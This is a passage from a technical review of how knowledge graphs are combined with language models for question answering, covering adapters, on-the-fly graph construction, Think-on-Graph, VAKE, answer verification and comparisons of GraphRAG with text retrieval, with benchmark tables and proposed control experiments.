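*KBLaM* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a model that receives facts as vectors at many of its layers. The vectors in the early layers varied little from fact to fact, and the researchers suspect that they act as instructions for using the vectors in later layers.

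Graph tokens can still improve accuracy a great deal. In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026), exact match on questions about GoodReads, a site for book reviews, was 76.6% with the normal graph tokens, 34.2% with shuffled ones and 9.8% with none. On biomedical questions the scores were 57.8%, 52.7% and 57.1%, so the graph added almost nothing there.

Another check is to keep the graph tokens and change the question. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) replaced a request to classify a paper by topic with a sentence about ducks planning a concert. A model that still gives the topic has learned to produce a label whenever it receives graph tokens, regardless of the question.

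### Adapters, soft prompts and mediators

Newer designs give the model more of the graph, but their controls often remove several things at once. *Beyond Textual Context* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents SSKG-LLM, which retrieves a small graph and encodes its words and links as vectors. An adapter then uses cross-attention to let each graph vector draw on the most relevant words of the question. The language model receives these vectors with the question and is fine-tuned with LoRA to use them.

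Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain over the original model. With Qwen1.5-14B, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 78.37% for the original model to 85.83% with fine-tuning but no graph, and to 86.32% with the full system, so the graph and its adapter added about half a point. On SIQA, they added 1.5 points of a 6.2-point gain. The ablation overstates the graph's benefit because its score with all the graph modules removed is also 78.37%, which means this control removed the training along with the graph. Zhang and colleagues did not test a random graph, so it is unclear whether even these small gains depend on the facts in the graph.

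*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports a more informative set of controls. Its system, GraSP, uses a graph neural network to turn each entity in a retrieved graph into a vector. A small language model receives these vectors, the question and the entities' names, and selects the relevant entities. GPT-5.2 then answers from the selected entities and their relations, written as text.

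On ComplexWebQuestions, GraSP answered 82.58% of questions correctly, compared with 78.72% without the graph vectors. It scored 79.63% when the small model received the triples as text instead, and 80.15% when the model received a text embedding of each triple. These last two versions supply the same facts in a different form, so GraSP's lead of 2.4 to 3 points over them is a reasonable estimate of what the graph network adds. The lead could still come partly from the network's extra trainable weights. Training the network on the same entities with scrambled links would show how much of the lead depends on the links being right.

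*The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) introduces GRALAN, which places a trained "mediator" between the graph and the language model. The mediator combines graph vectors with the question, then passes the language model one vector for the whole graph and one for each of the five most relevant entities. The language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, stays fixed. A classifier then uses the model's final state to select the answer from the entities in the graph.

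Pirrò varied the size of the retrieved graph, the training objective and the language model, but never removed or scrambled the graph. Removing it entirely would make little sense, since the classifier would have no entities to choose from. The language model's contribution is less clear in this design. GRALAN correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question in MetaQA, a set of questions about films, but so did TransferNet, an earlier graph method without a large language model.

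### One adapter for each entity

In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in which the correct facts caused the gain. For each of 150 films from MetaQA, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the film's triples, written as sentences, and on eight questions with answers. They tested each adapter on four other questions about the film. The language model, Qwen3.5-2B, received only the question, so any new knowledge had to come from the adapter's weights.

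On questions with a single answer, such as who directed a film, exact match rose from 0.007 to 0.250, a gain of 0.243. In a further test on 30 films, the researchers compared different adapters:

| Adapter | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.017 |
| Random weights | 0.000 |
| Another film's adapter | 0.017 |
| The film's own adapter | 0.300 |

Neither extra weights alone nor training on the wrong film helped. The model knew almost nothing about these films to begin with, so this test could not show whether a wrong adapter does harm.

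Pulici and colleagues then removed each film's own adapter and picked one from 120 others by similarity, using either the wording of the question or the adapters' weights. Exact match was 0.017 with either method, no better than with no adapter and about the same as with a random choice. The methods found related films, but those films' adapters didn't contain the answer.

This failure is narrower than it may seem, because two similar films rarely have the same director, writer and release year, so even perfect adapters could have failed the test. In practice the film's own adapter would be available, and Pulici and colleagues point out that a title search would find it for many questions. However, they had excluded films that share a title, for which title search is least reliable. Adapters trained on the combined facts of two films with the same title often failed to reproduce even the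 answers they were trained on.

The experiment matters for any method that is given the correct entity with each question, as ALIGNed-LLM is. Stored facts are useful only if the system finds the right entity, and a similar but wrong one may not help at all. Suppose a search chose the right film 60% of the time, the rate Banerjee and colleagues measured for name search on LC-QuAD 2.0. Exact match would then be about 0.6 × 0.300 + 0.4 × 0.017 = 0.19, and more than a third of the gain would be lost.

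Supplying the entity also gives the graph version an advantage over its baseline, which has to infer which company an ambiguous name refers to. Some of the gain would then come from the person or program that identified the entity, and even random vectors could produce that part of the gain.

### A control for graph embeddings

A single random-vector control would therefore not rule out every other explanation for ALIGNed-LLM's gains. A better experiment would train five versions of the same model that differ only in the extra vector, with the same questions, projection layer and number of passes through the data.

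| Extra vector | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|
| One learned vector for all questions | (starting point, with the same extra training) |
| A fixed random vector for each entity | Identifying the entity helps |
| TransE trained on a scrambled graph | The number and type of an entity's links help |
| TransE trained on the true graph without the test facts | The true links help the model infer missing facts |
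| TransE trained on the full graph | The embeddings supply the test facts themselves |

To scramble the graph, the researchers would swap the objects of triples that have the same relation. If BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp and DeltaCorp controls EpsilonCorp, the scrambled graph would have BetaCorp controlling EpsilonCorp and DeltaCorp controlling AlphaCorp. Each company would keep the same number of links of each type, but the links would connect it to the wrong companies. In the version that withholds the test facts, the researchers would also have to remove triples that reveal the answer, such as the same ownership link recorded in reverse.

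The company-ownership questions would suit this experiment best because their names are invented. The test set is also large enough that a two-point difference would be hard to explain by chance if repeated training runs agreed. The researchers could then ask the trained model about MyBank while giving it another bank's vector. If the model relies on the vector for its facts, it should often name the other bank's owner. They could also repeat the test with entities found by an ordinary name search, to measure how much of the gain remains when nobody supplies the correct entity.

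## Building a knowledge graph while answering a question

ALIGNed-LLM works only if someone has already built the right graph and identified the right entity in it. In Wu and colleagues' method, the language model builds its own graph for each question, so neither step is needed beforehand. The method also requires no training, so it works with commercial models such as GPT-4o.

### The four stages

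The method takes a question, Q, and produces three versions of a graph (G₀, G₁ and G*) before it answers.

1. Extract a seed graph, G₀. The model lists the useful entities in Q and the relations between them.
2. Expand the seed graph from memory into G₁. The model picks the entities that are unclear but crucial to the answer. For each one, it lists relations that might help and then fills in an object for each relation. It can repeat this for the new entities, up to three links from where it started.
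3. Correct or extend G₁ by searching, which produces G*. The model picks a triple it has not yet searched for and decides whether to correct it or expand on it. A program turns the triple into a query, collects results from Google and Wikipedia, and passes the three best-matching paragraphs to the model. The model then returns either one corrected triple or up to three new ones. It repeats this step five times.
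4. Answer from G*. The model receives the question and the graph, and has to name a single entity.

The second stage is breadth-first, so the model handles every entity one link away before any that are two links away. The main text describes one new triple per step, but the prompt asks for as many relations as will help. In the third stage, the program ranks paragraphs with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

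### Dag Achatz and the Symphonic Dances

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about Dag Achatz, a pianist who transcribed Leonard Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*. The task is to name the play the dances are based on.

In the first stage, the model extracts three entities: Dag Achatz, Symphonic Dances and Leonard Bernstein. The links between them come from the question, such as (Dag Achatz, transcribed, Symphonic Dances) and (Leonard Bernstein, composed, Symphonic Dances). This seed graph does not include a play.

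In the second stage, the model explores Symphonic Dances and adds (Symphonic Dances, is from, West Side Story) from memory. *West Side Story* is a musical, so the graph still lacks the answer.

In the third stage, the model can select this new triple to expand on. The search returns text about *West Side Story*, from which the model extracts (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet). The model can use its other four searches to check or extend other triples.

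The finished graph contains a path from Dag Achatz to *Symphonic Dances*, then to *West Side Story*, then to *Romeo and Juliet*. In the fourth stage, the model follows this path and answers "Romeo and Juliet". If the answer were wrong, a person could check the path for the faulty link. The example is easy, though, because most large models probably know that *West Side Story* retells *Romeo and Juliet* and so could have answered without searching.

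### Think-on-Graph and Generate-on-Graph

Wu and colleagues compare their method with two others that start from an existing graph. In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) have the model explore Freebase or Wikidata one link at a time. The model starts from the entities in the question and keeps the three most promising relations attached to them, then the three most promising entities at the other end of those relations. If it judges that it can now answer, it does so. Otherwise it moves one link further. If three links are not enough, it answers from its parametric knowledge. One question can require up to 22 calls to the model.

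The model can combine facts from the graph with facts from its memory. Suppose the question is which party holds the majority in the country whose capital is Canberra. The graph links Canberra to Australia but has no "majority party" relation. The model can take (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) from the graph and supply Albanese's party from memory.

With ChatGPT, Think-on-Graph raised accuracy on WebQSP to 76.2%, from 62.2% with step-by-step prompting. On ComplexWebQuestions, accuracy rose from 38.8% to between 57% and 59%, depending on the version of the method. *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) analysed Think-on-Graph's results and found that about 70% of its correct answers came directly from the paths it had explored, while fewer than 10% combined a path with the model's own knowledge.

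Generate-on-Graph therefore lets the model write missing triples itself. The model decides what to look up next, searches the graph for it, and generates a triple from memory if the search fails. For example, a question about the time zone of Apple's headquarters leads to Cupertino, but the graph may not record Cupertino's time zone. The program gives the model related triples, such as Cupertino's location in California. The model drafts (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time) several times, then reviews the drafts and keeps those most likely to be right.

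To test this, Xu and colleagues deleted from Freebase some of the triples needed for each question. On 1,000 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, GPT-4 scored 75.2% with the complete graph, 60.4% when they deleted needed triples with a probability of 40%, and 55.6% with no graph. Generating triples made little difference. When they removed that step from the Qwen-1.5-72B version, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.6% on the incomplete graph and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the complete one.

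GPT-3.5 did worse with a very incomplete graph than with none. With an 80% chance of deletion, it scored 34.4% using Generate-on-Graph, compared with 38.8% using step-by-step prompting without a graph. The remaining links may have led the model towards wrong answers it would not otherwise have considered.

Other systems add to a graph from documents while answering a question. *SUBQRAG* (2025) breaks the question into ordered sub-questions and extracts new triples from the source documents when its graph cannot answer one of them. *StepChain GraphRAG* (2025) also uses sub-questions and turns the passages it retrieves into triples. Both draw on a fixed collection of documents, as do systems that index a whole corpus as a graph in advance.

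### What memory and search each add

The table shows Wu and colleagues' results with Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta. The first three columns give judged accuracy in percent, and the last gives recall on SimpleQA. For methods without a knowledge graph, recall is how often the right answer appears in the model's reasoning or the retrieved text. Graph of Thoughts is a prompting method that arranges reasoning steps as a graph but does not build a graph of facts.

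| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA | SimpleQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 64.4 | 45.3 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 67.3 | 47.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Memory-only graph | 68.1 | 48.3 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| Text retrieval | 61.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 66.0 | 48.6 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 67.4 | 46.9 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Searched graph | 68.7 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 37.5 |

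On SimpleQA, almost all of the improvement came from searching. The full method beat step-by-step prompting by 25.4 points, with 2.4 coming from the memory-only graph and 23 from searching. On ComplexWebQuestions, the total gain was only 4.3 points, 3.7 of them from the memory-only graph. Searching added 0.6 points, or about 21 of the 3,519 questions.

This difference makes sense. SimpleQA targets GPT-4's weaknesses, so a weaker model is unlikely to have many of the answers in memory. Llama-4-Scout already answered almost two-thirds of ComplexWebQuestions without help, and faulty reference answers in that set limit how much any method can gain. Small differences mean little, because the searched graph's exact match on HotpotQA is 43.0% in one of the paper's tables and 42.1% in another.

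The memory-only graph contains only what the model already stored, so any gain must come from using that knowledge better. Writing down one link at a time may help a model recall facts, as reasoning did in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. But the graph method also lets the model write more text. Wu and colleagues limited each generation to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Building a graph takes several generations, while step-by-step prompting presumably has to fit its reasoning and answer into one.

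Extra calls to the model can improve accuracy without a graph. Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each question several times, step by step, and took the most common answer. Accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. Graph of Thoughts scored within a point of the memory-only graph on both ComplexWebQuestions and HotpotQA. A fairer baseline for the memory-only graph would be a vote among step-by-step answers that uses the same total number of tokens.

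Think-on-Graph and Generate-on-Graph did slightly worse on SimpleQA than step-by-step prompting. Wu and colleagues explain that a method tied to a fixed graph does well when the questions come from that graph, as with Freebase and ComplexWebQuestions, but does poorly on SimpleQA, whose sources are more varied. The graph they built through search therefore had an advantage on SimpleQA unrelated to how it organised facts.

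### Right answers that the model does not use

Searching helped some models much more than others. The table shows graph recall and accuracy on SimpleQA, in percent, before and after searching.

| Model | Graph recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.8 → 48.1 | 24.9 → 43.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 22.6 → 49.4 | 25.3 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 → 37.5 | 10.6 → 21.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 13.0 → 37.5 | 14.1 → 37.1 |
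| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 47.0 | 24.6 → 35.4 |

Recall rose by 22 to 27 points for every model. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose by almost as much as its recall, but accuracy rose less than half as much as recall for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Gemini-2.5-flash ended with the highest recall of the five and slightly lower accuracy than before. For at least 26% of the questions (more than 1,100), Gemini's graph contained the right answer but the model did not give it.

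Wu and colleagues do not explain this result. Recall may overstate how useful the graphs were. Five searches can add as many as 15 triples, and a graph with more names and dates is more likely to include the right one by accident, attached to the wrong thing. But this would affect all five models, and Llama-4-Scout still answered more questions correctly when its recall increased.

The 256-token limit is another possible cause. Gemini-2.5-flash can use tokens for reasoning before it answers, so a larger graph might have made it run out. But searching raised its accuracy by 7.4 points on ComplexWebQuestions and 4.8 on HotpotQA, so the problem would have to be specific to SimpleQA. Reading a sample of the 1,100 failures would probably show the cause, since a truncated answer is easy to tell from a wrong choice between two dates.

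### How a false triple survives

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can write false triples from memory and that these can spread through the graph. Suppose the model adds (Symphonic Dances, is from, On the Town), which names the wrong Bernstein musical. It then expands from *On the Town*, so everything further along that branch is about the wrong work. It might correctly add that the ballet *Fancy Free* inspired *On the Town* and then wrongly answer "Fancy Free", even though only one link in the path is false.

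The search stage can fix this error only if the model picks the false triple to check. It can run only five searches, and a graph three links deep can easily contain more than five triples, so the model has to recognise which of its own statements are doubtful. PEEK addresses a similar problem, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that models are especially bad at noticing errors about familiar subjects.

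Picking the false triple may not be enough to correct it. The program builds the query from the triple, so a search for Symphonic Dances and *On the Town* may return pages about *On the Town* that never mention Symphonic Dances. If the model finds no better version in the passages, its instructions allow it to return the original triple. Even if it corrects the triple, other triples that came from the error may remain, because Wu and colleagues describe no step that removes them.

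Accuracy also fell as HotpotQA questions required more links and the graphs grew larger. Wu and colleagues think the right answer is harder to pick out in a larger graph because there are more candidates. This is plausible, but questions with more links would be harder even if the graphs stayed the same size. If a model gets each link right 90% of the time, it gets a chain of three right only 73% of the time. Adding true but irrelevant triples to the graphs for questions with few links would show whether size itself lowers accuracy.

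The method is also limited to questions whose answer is a single entity, and it is slow. The search stage alone takes ten calls to the model, because selecting each triple takes one call and revising it takes another.

### Searching or structure?

Wu and colleagues attribute their method's lead over text retrieval to the graph, which lets the model search for specific facts that are wrong or missing. However, the two methods also differ in other ways. The full method searches both Wikipedia and Google, while the text baseline uses only Wikipedia. The full method also runs five searches and can use the results of earlier ones to choose later ones, whereas the baseline appears to retrieve its passages once.

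These differences seem to matter a great deal. On SimpleQA, text retrieval had a recall of 13.1%, compared with 37.5% for the searched graph. Both methods' accuracy was close to their recall (16.6% and 37.1%), so the text baseline seems to have done badly because it rarely found the right facts, not because Llama-4-Scout had trouble using facts written as text.

Access to Google may also have made some questions too easy. SimpleQA and HotpotQA are public, so a search could return a page that contains a question and its answer. Wu and colleagues don't mention blocking such pages.

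A comparison with plain-text notes from the same searches is missing. The researchers would run the graph method and save every query and every passage retrieved. They would then give the same passages, in the same order, to a model that writes sentences instead of triples. For example, it would write "Romeo and Juliet inspired West Side Story" instead of (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet). Its initial draft from memory would also be in sentences. Both versions would have the same limits on the number of notes and tokens.

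If the text version also reached about 37% on SimpleQA, writing the retrieved facts as triples would have no benefit. If it scored much lower, the triples would be helping the model use the evidence.

Because the queries stay fixed, this experiment could not show whether the graph led to better searches. A second text version could test that by choosing its own five searches on Google and Wikipedia, based on its notes so far. If it did worse than the version with the saved queries, the graph would have helped choose the searches.

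### Notes as sentences, triples or both

*Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Man and Nguyen, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Its system, Co-E, keeps notes as both sentences and triples. After each search, it merges overlapping sentences and removes contradicted ones, then extracts triples from what remains and combines them with triples from Wikidata. Finally, it rewrites the useful triples as sentences and tidies the notes again.

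In one example, the question is who the mother of George Washington's father was. The first search identifies the father as Augustine Washington. Co-E records this in both forms, so the next search can start from Augustine Washington. That search finds his mother, Mildred Warner.

They tested versions of Co-E with Qwen3-8B on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions. The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, for the version that explores several lines of reasoning before answering.

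| Notes | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Sentences and triples | 70.0 |
| Sentences only | 54.8 |
| Triples only | 55.0 |
| Both, without merging notes or removing contradictions | 49.5 |

Neither format alone was better than the other. Using both added 15 points, or about 19 questions, but it also gave the model more chances to check its work. Co-E tidies the notes again after adding the rewritten triples, and scores candidate answers once against the sentences and once against the triples. The notes also influence the next query, so the three versions probably did not find the same evidence. Keeping both formats without tidying them was worse than keeping either one alone, which suggests tidying matters at least as much as the format.

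Many of Co-E's remaining errors had little to do with how it organised its notes. Man and Nguyen attribute 45% of its failures on Bamboogle to retrieval, often because the sources repeatedly supported an incorrect value. In another 21%, the system usually had the relevant facts but followed a chain that was too short, too long or off by one link.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents DualGraph, a research agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The agent keeps an outline of its report and a separate knowledge graph of what it has found, then looks for gaps in the graph and turns them into search queries. In a report comparing the investors Duan, Buffett and Munger, for example, the graph had no link between Duan and the concept of opportunity cost, so the agent searched for one.

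Shi and colleagues compared DualGraph with a version that had only the outline. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, a judge model gave the reports an average score of 53.08 with the graph and 51.17 without it, using GPT-5. The agent with the graph also needed fewer rounds of searching (3.23 instead of 3.88). DualGraph writes the final report from the outline and the evidence cited there, without consulting the graph, so the graph's benefit must come mainly from better searches. The gain in score is small, but it is some evidence that a graph can help a model decide what to look for.

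The average number of effective citations per report rose from 66 to 80, but citation accuracy fell from 61% to 58%. If effective citations are those that support their claims, the number that failed to support theirs rose from about 42 to 59. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the scoring, which checks each citation separately even when a claim draws on several sources. Faulty triples were probably not the main cause, since only 2.4% of the triples they analysed had problems.

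### Training a model to write bridging triples

Researchers can train a model to recall missing facts instead of searching for them. A bridging triple connects the facts the model already has to the answer, as (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet) does in the Achatz example. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VAKE, a method that trains one model to write such triples for another.

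For each question, a program retrieves up to ten triples from a graph built from the question set's documents, leaving out any that contain the right answer. The first model, the writer, adds triples from memory. A second model, the answerer, then answers from the combined set. The answerer's weights stay fixed, so if its answer improves, the new triples must be the reason. The writer's reward depends on that answer:

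r = 0.6 · EM + 0.4 · F1 + r_fmt

EM (exact match) is 1 or 0 for a single answer. F1 here measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference, and r_fmt is a small bonus for well-formed output or a penalty for malformed output. Before that adjustment, "Romeo and Juliet" would earn 1. "Shakespeare's Romeo and Juliet" would earn 0.4 × 0.86 = 0.34, because it scores 0 on EM and 0.86 on F1.

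The writer makes eight attempts at each question. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to their advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the eight rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.7, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.6. This procedure is called GRPO, and developers also use it to train models to answer questions directly.

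The table gives judged accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. None of these versions reasons step by step before answering.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Model trained with GRPO to answer directly | 32.5 | 35.4 | 16.2 |
| Trained writer with fixed answerer | 33.1 | 40.9 | 20.0 |

The trained writer did better than direct training on all three sets, though by less than a point on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a second stage, Ying and colleagues trained the writer to reason and answer by itself, without inserting triples. It then scored 43.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 31.9% for a model trained only with ordinary GRPO and tested with reasoning.

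Triples from an untrained writer raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA only from 27.2% to 27.6%, so the trained writer's gain came from learning which facts to write. A writer trained to produce sentences might have learned this equally well, but Ying and colleagues did not test one.

It is also unclear how many of the triples are true. GPT-4o classified between 80% and 96% of them, depending on the writer's size, as impossible to derive from the triples supplied with the question. Ying and colleagues conclude that these came from the writer's parametric knowledge. But an invented triple would also be impossible to derive, and the test did not check whether the triples were correct.

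A false triple earns the same reward as a true one if it leads the answerer to the right answer. The writer could also guess the answer and put it in a triple, such as (Symphonic Dances, based on, Romeo and Juliet), without recalling the link through *West Side Story*. That triple would only restate the guess, so it would give a person checking the reasoning no extra evidence.

In another test, Ying and colleagues took correct triples that the writer had produced from memory, hid the object of each and asked several models to fill it in. The trained writer filled in 35.2% correctly, while untrained models with up to 72 billion weights each managed less than 27%. This suggests that training improved recall, although the test favours the writer because it had produced the triples itself.

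### Checking a drafted answer

A graph can also be used to check an answer after the model has written it. Wang and colleagues' survey divides the methods for doing this into those that detect errors and those that correct them. GraphEval and GCA detect errors by turning the draft into triples and looking for contradictions. KGR corrects errors by extracting the draft's main claims, comparing them with a trusted graph and prompting the model to revise its answer.

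*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, points out that starting from the draft has an advantage over looking up only the question. The question about Dag Achatz doesn't mention *West Side Story*, but a draft answer probably would. A program could then look up *West Side Story* and find *Romeo and Juliet*.

Looking for contradictions within a draft can catch only some errors. If a model generates a wrong birthday and repeats it throughout, the draft's triples are consistent. Comparing the draft with an outside graph could reveal the error, but only if the graph records the real date. If the graph records no date, the program should treat the claim as unverified rather than false.

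*FactAlign* (Rashad, Zahran and colleagues, 2024) checks statements by aligning knowledge graphs and makes a related distinction between two types of hallucination: intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. It had an F1 of 0.889 for detecting hallucinations in biographies written by GPT-3 and 0.825 for telling the two types apart in summaries. The detection score is hard to interpret without knowing how common hallucinations were in the test. If three-quarters of the statements were hallucinations, a program that flagged every statement would score 0.86.

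Turning a draft into triples can also introduce errors. "Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan until 2022" is true, but a program might reduce it to (Nur-Sultan, capital of, Kazakhstan), which is out of date. A simpler approach is to compare the draft directly with the retrieved text. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes this approach, a graph-based check, and a third method in which a model corrects the answer with as few changes as possible and a program counts each change as a hallucination.

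An answer can pass every factual check and still be wrong. If a model answers the question about Dag Achatz with "The Symphonic Dances are from West Side Story", its one triple is true and any good graph would support it, but the correct answer is a play and West Side Story is a musical.

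## Graphs compared with text search

Wu and colleagues' method builds a small graph for each question, and most of its gain on SimpleQA came from searching. An organisation with a fixed collection of documents can instead build one large graph in advance and use it for every question, or it can search the documents' text directly, which is simpler.

### How GraphRAG indexes a collection

In ordinary text retrieval, a program cuts documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens and computes an embedding for each. When a question arrives, the program gives the model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The model reads the original wording, but the program scores each chunk separately, so for the question about Dag Achatz, it might miss a chunk on the origins of *West Side Story* that mentions neither Achatz nor the *Symphonic Dances*.

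GraphRAG, a system from Microsoft, does much more work before the first question. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, describe the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Extract. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and relations in it, with a short description of each.
2. Merge. The system combines what different chunks contain about the same entity into one node with one summary.
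3. Group. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are sets of closely linked entities. Small communities sit inside larger ones.
4. Summarise. The language model writes a report on each community, using the reports on small communities to write those on larger ones.
5. Retrieve. A "local" search finds entities that match the question and collects their links, descriptions and small-community reports. A "global" search uses only the reports on large communities.

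Information can be lost at each of the first four steps. The model may overlook a relation, merge BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa, or leave an important date out of a summary. Extracting and summarising also require language-model calls for the whole collection, including parts nobody will ask about.

Extracting a graph from text loses a lot of information. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini build graphs from the documents behind two question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Only about 66% of the answers appeared as entities in each graph. Retrieval then missed more of the answers. For HotpotQA, the retrieved triples contained the answer 39% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary text chunks.

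### Passages against four kinds of graph

Han and colleagues used the same chunk size and embedding model for every method, and used Llama-3.1-8B to write all the answers. They tested GraphRAG's two kinds of search and a simpler system that retrieves triples, with or without their source text. HippoRAG2 uses a graph of entities only to choose chunks, so the model still reads original text. RAPTOR groups similar chunks and summarises them at several levels, without extracting entities or relations.

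The table gives F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) for the first two sets and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG, whose questions mostly draw on several documents. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chunks | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples with their text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
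| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 |

Text chunks did best on Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer. HippoRAG2 did best on the two multi-hop sets, about three points ahead of text chunks and just over one point ahead of GraphRAG's local search. Replacing the text with triples did far worse than any other method, so the graph seems more useful for finding text than for replacing it.

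On MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG's local search improved accuracy most on questions about the order of events, from 31% to 51%. It did worse than text chunks on questions that the documents can't answer, where the model should say that there isn't enough information. The model did so 96% of the time with text chunks and 80% with local search. With global search it did so only 19% of the time, probably because a broad summary contains something that looks relevant to almost any question.

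Much of GraphRAG's lead came from giving the model more text. On MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG's local search supplied an average of 9,770 tokens per question, compared with 3,631 for text retrieval. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B writing the answers, accuracy was 71.2% for GraphRAG and 65.8% for text retrieval. When Han and colleagues retrieved more chunks to match GraphRAG's length, text retrieval reached 71.0%, almost closing the gap. GraphRAG still did better on questions about time (49% against 44%).

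HippoRAG2's results are harder to explain by length, because it passes ordinary chunks of text to the model. But its advantage is not consistent. On multi-hop questions from NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, it scored 47.8% and plain text search scored 47.3%.

A better graph can help a strong model. GraphRAG's accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B rose from 71.2% to 75.1% when GPT-4o, rather than GPT-4o-mini, built the graph. With the 8B model, accuracy stayed at about 69%.

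### Harder questions about novels and medicine

In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that question sets such as HotpotQA are too simple to show what graphs can do, because most of their questions only require finding a few separate facts. They wrote new questions about old novels and medical guidelines, at four levels of difficulty. One easy question is which region of France Mont St. Michel is in. At the hardest level, the model has to retell a scene from a novel as a newspaper article.

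The table compares accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. The text method includes reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved chunks by relevance. Each cell gives the percentage scores for novels, then medicine.

| Task | Text chunks | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 60.9 / 64.7 | 60.1 / 66.3 | 49.3 / 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 / 58.6 | 53.4 / 62.0 | 50.9 / 47.0 |
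| Summarising | 51.3 / 65.8 | 64.1 / 63.1 | 64.4 / 41.9 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 / 60.6 | 48.3 / 68.1 | 39.1 / 53.1 |

HippoRAG2 did better than text search in six of the eight comparisons. On novels, it led by about ten points in reasoning and almost 13 in summarising. Its prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, only slightly more than for text search, so length doesn't explain these leads. Microsoft's GraphRAG did worse than text search on every medical task. Which graph system was used mattered at least as much as whether a graph was used at all.

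The way Xiang and colleagues wrote the questions may favour graphs. They turned the source texts into networks of entities and relations, then generated questions from pieces of those networks. A system that extracts a similar network has an advantage that it might not have with questions from real readers.

Finding more of the evidence didn't always lead to better answers. On complex reasoning questions about novels, HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the necessary evidence but answered 39% of the questions correctly, while HippoRAG2 retrieved 70% and answered 53% correctly. HippoRAG's prompts were seven times as long as HippoRAG2's and less relevant to the question, so the model may have had trouble picking out what mattered.

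### Using both

Text search and GraphRAG fail on partly different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.6% of the questions correctly only with GraphRAG and 11.6% only with text search. A program that always picked the right method would therefore score about 81%, compared with 69% for GraphRAG alone. Some of that 12-point gain is probably luck, because two runs of the same method would also differ in which questions were answered correctly.

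Han and colleagues tried two ways of combining text search with GraphRAG. In the first, a language model decided whether each question needed a single fact or a chain of reasoning, then sent it to text search or GraphRAG accordingly. With Llama-3.1-70B, this improved on the better single method by 1.1%. In the second, the answering model received the results of both searches, which raised the improvement to 6.4%. The second approach takes more computation and gives the model the longest input, so some of its benefit may again come from length. For summaries, it was often no better than text search alone.

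Microsoft's researchers reported GraphRAG's best results on summaries, using a language model as the judge. Han and colleagues found that such judges can be very sensitive to the order in which they see the summaries. On summaries of meetings, GPT-4o judged local GraphRAG's summary more complete 97% of the time when it came first and 12% of the time when it came second. GPT-5.4 was less affected. Averaged over both orders, it rated text search more complete than GraphRAG's global search in 97% of these comparisons, but slightly favored global search for diversity.

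### What the index costs

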